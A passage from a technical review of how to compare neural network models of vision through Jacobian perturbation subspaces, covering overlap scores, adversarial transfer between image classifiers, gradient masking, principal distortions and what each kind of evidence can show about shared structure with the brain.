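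The choice of network also matters. In the macaque experiments, the standard and robustified models had the same number of training photographs and the same kind of readout, but gave very different degrees of control. Adversarial training may help by making a network's features less responsive to fine detail, so that errors in the weights do less damage. To separate the effect of the network from the effect of the amount of data, one could refit the same networks with more data and see whether their subspaces become more alike. Researchers can collect much more data in monkeys. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, fitted a robustified ResNet-50 to IT responses to at least 10,000 photographs, over 20 times as many as McNeal and Ratan Murty had.

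### How brain-like the robustified models are

McNeal and Ratan Murty regard a large response to an imperceptible change as a flaw, because they expect the brain's responses to be stable. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested the stability of macaque visual neurons with adversarial attacks and found them about as susceptible as robustly trained networks. They call this a lower bound, since a better attack might change the neurons' responses more. So some sensitivity to tiny changes is normal in a brain, and a model can be too stable to match it well.

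Robustified models can differ from people even if they have the right amount of sensitivity. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust image classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. For each pair of classifiers, they searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that one classifier confidently put in one class and the other in a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, but each classifier predicted it only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance.

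The four classifiers' scores understate how well they agree with people. When two classifiers give opposite answers to a two-way question, one of them always matches the person, so the average over the four has to be about 50%. The result mainly shows that none of the four was clearly more human-like than the rest. It is fairer to test classifiers on pictures designed to make two other models disagree. On the full set of pictures, 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make them, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That is still a gap, but a much smaller one than the four classifiers' scores suggest.

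Hoak, Li and McDaniel also found that, across 144 models, robustness correlated only weakly with average alignment to human brain and behavioural data.

Reznik and colleagues' pictures show that robust classifiers with different architectures can disagree confidently about the same picture. This doesn't directly contradict the findings on small perturbations or on neurons, because the pictures involve large changes and choices between classes. These four classifiers would be good for testing McNeal and Ratan Murty's second finding. If their perturbation subspaces overlap much more than those of standard networks with the same architectures, and more than those of a control with matched smoothness, adversarial training itself makes networks more alike.

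## What a high or low overlap shows about shared structure

McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude from their low scores that standard models predict the brain through "distinct and idiosyncratic coding axes". But inferring shared structure from a high overlap, or different structure from a low one, can be wrong. Two models with identical perturbation subspaces can respond very differently to the same change. Models can also agree on every image in a dataset even when their sensitive directions are almost perpendicular.

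### Full overlap between models that react differently

Take two models with three pixels and two responses:

$$J_A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_B=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&10&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both models depend only on the first two pixels, so with $k=2$ their subspaces are the same plane. The mean principal cosine is 1, and the projection energy is 1 in both directions. But if we raise the first pixel by 0.1, model A's first response rises by 1 and model B's falls by 0.1. If we raise the second pixel by 0.1, A's second response rises by 0.1 and B's rises by 1. The models differ in which pixel has the larger effect and in whether the first response rises or falls. The leading cosine is 0 because of the first difference, but none of the scores detects the difference in sign.

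The general pattern is $J_B=CJ_A$ for some invertible matrix $C$, here with $-0.1$ and 10 on its diagonal. Like rescaling the responses, multiplying by such a matrix leaves the span of the gradients unchanged, so the overlap is perfect whenever $k=m$. Conversely, if each model's gradients are linearly independent and the subspaces coincide, such a $C$ must exist. A perfect score therefore shows that the two models are insensitive to the same small changes, and that a fixed matrix, which can be any invertible one, converts one model's first-order response change into the other's.

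Two encoding models could have an overlap of 1 simply because they use the same network. Suppose the layer that feeds the readout has only 50 features, and we fit one readout to 50 voxels in the face area and another to 50 voxels in the scene area. If both readout matrices are invertible, both models' subspaces equal the span of the 50 feature gradients, so the overlap is 1 even though the models predict responses in different brain areas. Real layers have many more features, but the shared features will still raise the overlap whenever a few strong ones dominate.

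Scores between 0 and 1 have a similar interpretation. Suppose we add faint white noise to the image many times and record how both models' responses fluctuate. The covariance matrix of A's fluctuations is proportional to $J_AJ_A^\top$, and the covariance between A's and B's is proportional to $J_AJ_B^\top$. If we standardise each model's responses so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable, the covariance matrix between the models becomes $V_A^\top V_B$, apart from rotations. Its singular values are the principal cosines, which are therefore the canonical correlations between the two models' fluctuations. Standardising removes the sensitivity strengths, because it scales the weakest fluctuations up to the size of the strongest.

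Comparing singular values as well as directions can still miss another kind of disagreement. If model B's Jacobian has the same rows as model A's in the opposite order, then $J_B^\top J_B=J_A^\top J_A$, and every comparison of singular values and right singular vectors shows perfect agreement. Ignoring row order is useful for hidden units, whose order is arbitrary, but wrong for predicted voxels, since voxel 1 is the same piece of brain tissue in both models. The signed cosine between the two models' gradients for each voxel reveals the disagreement. It takes little extra computation because these gradients are the rows of the Jacobians, which the study already has. In the opening example, the cosines are $-1$ for the first response and 1 for the second.

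### Low overlap between models that agree on the data

Now let each model have one response and two inputs:

$$f_A=x_1,\qquad f_B=x_1+100\,x_2.$$

Suppose $x_2$ is 0 in every data point, like a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. The models then agree on all the data, but their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(1,100)$, and the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{10{,}001}$, or about 0.01. Both models use $x_1$ in exactly the same way, so a low cosine does not show that two models share no features.

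The low score does show a real difference, and we can say exactly what it is. Let $p$ be the projection energy of A's leading direction in B's subspace, with $k=m$. Remove from $v_{A1}$ the part that lies in B's subspace and scale the rest to length 1. Model B doesn't respond to this new direction at all, to first order. Its cosine with $v_{A1}$ is $\sqrt{1-p}$, so it changes A's response by at least

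$$\sigma_{A1}\sqrt{1-p}.$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.0001. The direction is $(100,-1)$, scaled to length 1. Moving the input along it changes $f_A$ by 99.995% of the maximum and does not change $f_B$. So a low projection energy guarantees that some small change of the input has nearly the greatest possible effect on A and no first-order effect on B, though such changes may never occur in natural images.

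To bring in the data, we can measure each change of the input relative to how much the images themselves vary. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the images, this means replacing $J$ with $J\Sigma^{1/2}$, which is one more choice of input unit. Let $x_1$ have a standard deviation of 1 and $x_2$ one of 0.001. The gradients become $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, and the cosine rises from 0.01 to 0.995. If two models have a low overlap in pixel units and a high one in these units, they mostly disagree about changes that hardly ever occur. (A thousand photographs are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 150,528 pixel values, but the average frequency spectrum of photographs gives a rough version of it.)

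Sometimes a low overlap does come from different features. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) constructed an example in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and perturbations that fooled one fooled the other more than 60% of the time. Then they changed two pixels near the centre of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this difference because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels together and tell the digits apart perfectly. After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations no longer transferred between them.

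The two cases would be hard to distinguish using input gradients. In one, both models use the same feature to solve the task, but one model is also sensitive to something that never varies. In the other, the models solve the task with different information. An experimenter can tell which case applies by changing the suspected feature and measuring how both models' outputs change. Removing the two-pixel clue should hurt the quadratic model's performance but not the linear model's.

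### From overlap to transfer

Transfer is easier to pin down, because to first order it follows from the two Jacobians. Take a step of length $\epsilon$ along model A's leading direction. Model B's response changes by about $\epsilon J_Bv_{A1}$. Writing $J_B$ as its singular value decomposition and using the fact that the left singular vectors are perpendicular gives

$$\|\Delta r_B\|^2\approx\epsilon^2\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_{Bi}^2\,(v_{Bi}^\top v_{A1})^2.$$

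The most that any step of this length can do to B is $\epsilon\sigma_{B1}$. Dividing by its square gives the relative transfer

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\sigma_{Bi}^2}{\sigma_{B1}^2}\,(v_{Bi}^\top v_{A1})^2.$$

Projection energy is the same sum without the weights $\sigma_{Bi}^2/\sigma_{B1}^2$. The first weight is 1 and the others lie between 0 and 1, so with $k=m$

$$(\text{leading cosine})^2\le T\le\text{projection energy}.$$

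In the opening example, A's leading direction is the first pixel, which is B's weaker direction, so the leading cosine is 0. The projection energy is 1 because a perturbation along A's leading direction lies entirely inside B's subspace. $T$ is $1/100$ because this perturbation has 1% of the greatest possible squared effect on B, or 10% of the greatest possible change.

A low projection energy is good evidence of weak first-order transfer. If it is 0.01, A's best perturbation can have at most 10% of the effect on B that B's own best perturbation has. A high leading cosine is good evidence of strong transfer. If the projection energy is high but the leading cosine is low, transfer could be strong or weak. $T$ takes no more computation than the other scores, so a study of transfer might as well report it.

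With a single response, the formula reduces to the earlier product of step length, gradient length and cosine. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) likewise names the size of the target's gradients and their alignment with the source's as factors in transfer. It adds a third factor, the bumpiness of the source model's loss, which is the measure of error that an attack tries to raise. A complex source's loss can have many small local peaks, and an attack that climbs one of them may fail even on the same kind of model trained on different data. In tests on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, simpler models usually made better sources.

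Some papers consider only alignment. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence built from several image filters, defines the "gradient consensus" of two filters as the squared cosine between their loss gradients, and equates a high value with high transferability. For small steps, and relative to the target's own maximum, the squared cosine is exactly $T$. But like the leading cosine, it doesn't depend on the sign, so two filters with opposite gradients have a consensus of 1. Opposed gradients are plausible, since pairs of same-size convolutional networks in Dhawan's fly-vision study had an average gradient cosine slightly below zero.

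### When the step is no longer small

Everything so far holds for very small steps. Suppose B has one response, its gradient has length $G$, and the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance. Moving a distance $\epsilon$ in a direction whose cosine with the gradient is $c$ changes the response by $\epsilon Gc$, with an error of at most $\beta\epsilon^2/2$. The first-order term is sure to be the larger of the two only while

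$$\epsilon<\frac{2Gc}{\beta}.$$

The guarantee covers shorter steps as the cosine gets smaller. At a cosine of 0.01, it covers steps only a fiftieth as long as at 0.5. This is a problem because a cosine near zero is when one would like to conclude that nothing transfers.

For example, let $f_A=x_1$ and $f_B=x_2+x_1^2/2$. At the origin the gradients are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. A step of 0.1 along $x_1$ changes $f_B$ by only 0.005, close to the zero change the cosine suggests. But a step of 2 along $x_1$ changes $f_B$ by 2, as much as a step of 2 along the gradient of $f_B$ at the origin.

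Low overlap can also be an artefact of tiny ripples. Let $f_A=x_1$ again and

$$f_B=x_1+0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x_2).$$

These functions never differ by more than 0.01, but the ripple adds a slope of up to 100 along $x_2$, so the cosine between their gradients is below 0.02 at two-thirds of all inputs. A step of 1 along A's gradient changes both functions by exactly 1, so it transfers perfectly. At any of those inputs, a first-order estimate predicts that a step of 1 along B's gradient will change $f_B$ by at least 50, but the actual change is less than 0.05. B's Jacobian is correct, but the linear estimate it gives approximates $f_B$ well only over distances of about a ten-thousandth.

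*TRS* (2021) illustrates the general point with two classifiers whose decision boundaries almost coincide although their gradients are perpendicular nearly everywhere. The paper proves a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers, of the form $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $C$ and $k$ are positive and $S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' loss gradients over all inputs. The bound is weaker for less smooth models. It is also very loose. Every attack transfers between two identical models, yet the bound for them is never above zero as long as the denominator in its full form is positive. The paper also proves an upper bound, which shows that smoothness and perpendicular gradients together do guarantee low transfer. The experiments are more convincing. The paper trains groups of networks with one penalty for similar gradients and another for lack of smoothness. These groups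 resisted attacks better than groups trained with six earlier methods on three image datasets, and both penalties contributed.

Adversarial training can make this problem worse. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) searched 500 images that several versions of Inception v3 classified correctly for mutually perpendicular perturbations that were partly aligned with the gradient and changed the classification. The standard network had more than 50 such perturbations at 30% of the images. For one adversarially trained version, the search found none at about 80% of the images and 90 or more at most of the others. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, in which training spoils the local gradient without moving the decision boundary much. If a network like this has a low overlap with another model, the spoiled gradient may be the only cause. A study of adversarially trained models should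 therefore check that their Jacobians predict the effect of steps as large as the perturbations its conclusions cover.

### Shared adversarial subspaces

Research on adversarial transfer also describes a shared subspace, but its dimensions mean something different. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular steps of a given length would each fool a network, and they found all of these steps from one gradient $g$. The squared cosines between $g$ and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So if a step needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$ to fool the network, at most $1/\alpha^2$ perpendicular directions can work, and it is possible to construct that many.

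Suppose the permitted step is 6.6 times as long as the step needed along the gradient. A direction then needs a cosine of only $1/6.6$ with the gradient, and about 44 orthogonal directions can meet that requirement. A model with one response, whose perturbation subspace has one dimension, can therefore have an adversarial subspace of 44 dimensions, mostly because the permitted step is longer than necessary.

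For two fully connected networks that read handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 such directions in the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the figures were 15.18 and 2.24. These counts are not a reliable measure of shared sensitive directions, because two models can share many adversarial directions even if their gradients are perpendicular. A single step can point partly along both gradients. *D4* (2022), which combines deepfake detectors that each see different spatial frequencies, extends the bound to several such models and finds that $n$ of them may reduce the dimension by a factor of $n$. If two models have perpendicular gradients of equal length, so that the leading cosine is 0, up to 22 of the 44 directions could still fool both.

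Tramèr and colleagues found their directions using only the source network, which makes the transfer more informative. The average cosine of those directions with the target's gradient is $\alpha$ times the cosine between the two networks' gradients, so if the gradients were perpendicular, the average first-order effect on the target would be zero. But they took long steps, of length 5. In a related measurement on digits, the source's decision boundary was on average 1.64 away along its adversarial direction. The target's boundary was only 0.32 farther if the target was undefended, and 0.63 farther if it was adversarially trained. A step of 5 goes well past both networks' boundaries. The finding is therefore about where the networks change their answers, a much coarser kind of shared structure than matching sensitive directions.

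In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to control for the size of the step. They argue that the usual attacks, which change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, may succeed simply by damaging the image. Their main test allows 4/255 and uses only images that every model originally classified correctly. They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of attacking the target directly, much as $T$ divides by B's own maximum. Under these rules, robust classifiers with different architectures still shared weaknesses, and they shared much more than a robust and a non-robust network with the same architecture did.

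This supports the idea that robust training itself makes networks alike, which McNeal and Ratan Murty couldn't test because they had only one robustified architecture. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds that perturbations from adversarially trained networks transfer more widely, but reports that perturbations can transfer strongly between closely related architectures after ordinary training too. The paper traces both results to which parts of the image the networks use. Its attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to the answer, follow meaningful parts of the image in adversarially trained networks and are more localised in most standard ones.

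How well adversarial examples transfer between two models also depends on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two kinds of attack and found that transfer depended more on whether the detectors had the same underlying network for one kind, and more on shared pretraining and training data for the other. Two attacks can perturb inputs along different directions within the same pair of subspaces, so the transfer rate for one attack is weak evidence about the subspaces as a whole.

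### More similar gradients without better transfer

Dhawan's fly-vision study of October 2026 measured both gradient similarity and transfer in the 50 trained versions of flyvis and six ordinary convolutional networks. Each network's input was a movie of a moving striped pattern, and its output was the direction of motion. Dhawan optimised a perturbation until one network's output was more than 90 degrees wrong, then tested the other networks on the same perturbed movie. In one test, each perturbation was only as strong as it had to be to cause that error in the network it was optimised on. In the other, all the perturbations had the same strength limit.

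| Source and target | Average gradient cosine | Transfer, just strong enough for the source | Transfer, same limit for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flyvis versions | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Two convolutional networks, same size | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Two convolutional networks, different sizes | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Flyvis to convolutional | −0.005 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Convolutional to flyvis | −0.005 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

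Gradient similarity does not decide transfer, because the flyvis versions rank first in only one of the two tests, the one with the same perturbation limit for all. That limit was 0.32 times the pattern's contrast, more than the 0.23 or so that a typical flyvis version needed.

In the last two rows, perturbations under the fixed limit transferred from flyvis to the convolutional networks almost twice as often as the other way, even though the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions. A likely reason is that some of the convolutional networks are easier to fool. Perturbations of only about 0.13 times the contrast were enough to fool the smallest ones.

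The comparison between the first two rows is weak evidence. The three pairs of same-size convolutional networks give only 24 outcomes, so the success rates of 0.29 and 0.50 represent 7 and 12 successes. The attacks also took 60 steps with a limit on each pixel, and by the end a perturbation may have been only weakly related to the gradient at the unperturbed movie. The study is good evidence that a difference of 0.2 in average cosine doesn't reliably predict which networks share weaknesses, though a much larger difference might.

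### Methods that keep the sensitivity strengths

Overlap scores fail on the opening example because they discard the singular values. The simplest repair is to compare the matrices $J^\top J$ themselves, for instance by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine between the lists:

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\sigma_{Ai}^2\sigma_{Bj}^2\,(v_{Ai}^\top v_{Bj})^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_{Ai}^4}\sqrt{\sum_j\sigma_{Bj}^4}}.$$

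The weighted score for the opening example is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02, although the mean principal cosine is 1. For the pair of models that shared their strong direction and differed only in a very weak one, the weighted score is almost exactly 1, although the mean principal cosine is 0.5. In both cases the weighted score better reflects how similarly the models behave, but it still can't detect a change of sign.

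A different approach is to look for the perturbations on which two models disagree most. Zhou, Chun and colleagues, in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (2023), choose the direction that maximises the ratio of the models' squared sensitivities, and the direction that minimises it:

$$\frac{\delta^\top J_A^\top J_A\,\delta}{\delta^\top J_B^\top J_B\,\delta}.$$

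The solutions satisfy the generalised eigenvalue problem $J_A^\top J_A\,\delta=\lambda\,J_B^\top J_B\,\delta$. Feather and colleagues call the solutions generalised eigen-distortions. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the ratio of model A's squared sensitivity to model B's. In the opening example, within the plane of the first two pixels, $\lambda$ is 100 for the first pixel and 0.01 for the second, so A is ten times as sensitive as B to the first and a tenth as sensitive to the second.

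Unlike the cosines used in this field, the ratio doesn't depend on the unit of distance, because both models receive the same physical change and its length cancels. Multiplying one model's responses by a constant changes all the ratios by the same factor, so it doesn't change which directions are chosen.

The method must be modified when a model has fewer responses than pixels. With 50 voxels, model B does not respond to at least 150,478 directions, and the ratio is infinite for any of them that A responds to. Zhou and colleagues then choose the change that moves A most among those that do not affect B. This is the best version of the perturbation constructed above, so it moves A by at least $\sigma_{A1}\sqrt{1-p}$. The choice does depend on the unit of distance, because the search compares steps of equal length.

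Zhou and colleagues showed such perturbations to people. They trained two small networks to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, one with a penalty that favours sparse weights and one with a penalty that favours small weights. The two networks had similar reconstruction errors. For each of 200 digits, they asked two participants which of the two most informative perturbations was easier to see. One participant's answers favoured the sparse network for 78% of the digits, and the other's for 80%. Two participants is a small sample, but their results agree closely, and each digit needed only one judgement.

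Their other test compared two models of colour vision with different assumptions about noise in the eye's receptors. One model made errors in the green-yellow range and the other in the purple-red range, so the researchers built a model that combined both kinds of noise, and it fitted human colour discrimination better than either original. An overlap score would have shown that the two models differed, but not which was accurate for which colours.

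### Principal distortions

With many models, comparing every pair becomes expensive. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, which would need 182 generalised eigen-distortions for each image. Feather and colleagues instead look for two distortions that separate the whole set. Write $d_n(\delta)=\|J_n\delta\|$ for the sensitivity of model $n$, and describe each model by one number, the logarithm of its sensitivity to a distortion $u$ relative to a distortion $v$. The principal distortions are the $u$ and $v$ for which this number varies most across the $N$ models:

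$$\max_{u,v}\ \sum_{n=1}^N\left(\log\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}-\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^N\log\frac{d_m(u)}{d_m(v)}\right)^2.$$

For two models, the solution is the pair of generalised eigen-distortions. In the opening example, $u$ is the first pixel and $v$ is the second. Model A's score is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and model B's is about $-2.3$.

After trying the method on four simple models of early vision, Feather and colleagues applied it to several layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, using 100 photographs. In relative terms, AlexNet was consistently more sensitive to distortions concentrated in textured, high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet-50 to distortions concentrated in smooth parts such as plain backgrounds. The same difference appeared in three copies of each network trained from different random seeds, so it wasn't specific to one training run. Adding one of these distortions to a photograph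 tended to change one network's classification but not the other's, which shows that the difference extends beyond infinitesimal changes to the image.

*Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry* (Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues, 2025) then adds differently trained versions of both networks, in two comparisons of 26 layers each. One pair was trained on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the content of each photograph but replaces its texture, to make networks rely less on texture. The principal distortions still separated the networks by architecture. The other pair was adversarially trained, on images altered to cause errors. In that comparison, the distortions separated the standard networks from the adversarially trained ones, regardless of architecture. The standard networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially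 trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and to shading around edges.

The adversarial training result is the most direct evidence so far that robust training changes sensitivity similarly in two architectures. It doesn't show that the two robust networks have overlapping subspaces, because the method picks the axis on which the networks differ most, and two networks can fall on the same side of that axis even if their leading directions are perpendicular. The Stylized ImageNet result shows only that any effect of training on that dataset was smaller than the effect of architecture.

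Besides the unrealistic noise model, Feather and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivities are certain to hold only very close to the original image. The logarithms can become infinite if a model ignores some directions completely, so they suggest adding a small constant to every eigenvalue. Because the method is designed to find disagreement, it will return two distortions even for models that are almost the same, so the spread of the scores matters as much as the pictures.

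### Matching the claim to the evidence

"Shared structure" can mean at least four things, and an overlap score is direct evidence for only one of them. Given a suitable control and a realistic upper reference, the score measures whether two models share local sensitive directions. Whether perturbations transfer between the models depends on step size, so transfer needs to be tested at the step sizes of interest, in both directions, with the sign of the effect reported. The test should also include perturbations of the same length from an unrelated model, because random noise is too weak a baseline.

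Testing a claim about shared features requires images in which only the feature varies. To test their account of AlexNet and ResNet-50, Feather and colleagues blurred either the main object or the background of 72 photographs and recomputed the distortions. The distortion that AlexNet was more sensitive to moved to the part that was still sharp, and the one that ResNet-50 was more sensitive to moved to the blurred part. This rules out the simpler explanation that AlexNet responds to objects and ResNet-50 to backgrounds. To show that two models share a feature, one would want the sensitive directions of both to follow it in this way.

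Measurements at the input cannot establish that two networks share a mechanism. Suppose one network computes $x_1+x_2$ by adding two hidden units that hold $x_1$ and $x_2$. A second network's hidden units hold $x_1+2x_2$ and $x_2$, and it subtracts the second from the first. The two networks give the same output for every input, so their Jacobians are equal everywhere and every input perturbation has the same effect on both. But if we switch off the second hidden unit in each, the first network returns $x_1$ and the second returns $x_1+2x_2$.

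Dhawan found differences of this kind among the 50 flyvis networks, which all have the same wiring. When the output of T4 and T5, the fly's main motion-detecting cells, was silenced, 40 networks reproduced their normal answers on at most two of eight test movies, while two networks still did so on at least six. Those cells also feed the network's readout directly, so the test doesn't isolate their role in the circuit. A search for small sets of cell types that preserve the cells' preference for particular directions of motion succeeded in only 25 networks, and the sets varied among them. A mechanism found in one trained network may not operate in another, so a claim that networks share a mechanism needs interventions in several of them.

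| Claim | Evidence it needs | Result that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The models share local sensitive directions | Overlap above a matched control, at many images, with the singular values | A score above that of uniformly random directions |
| Perturbations transfer | Measured effects at the relevant step sizes, relative to the target's own maximum | A high projection energy |
| The models use the same features | Controlled images in which both models' responses follow the feature | High overlap, or transfer of large visible changes |
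| The models share a mechanism | Matching effects of interventions on internal parts, in several trained copies | Identical responses and Jacobians at every input |
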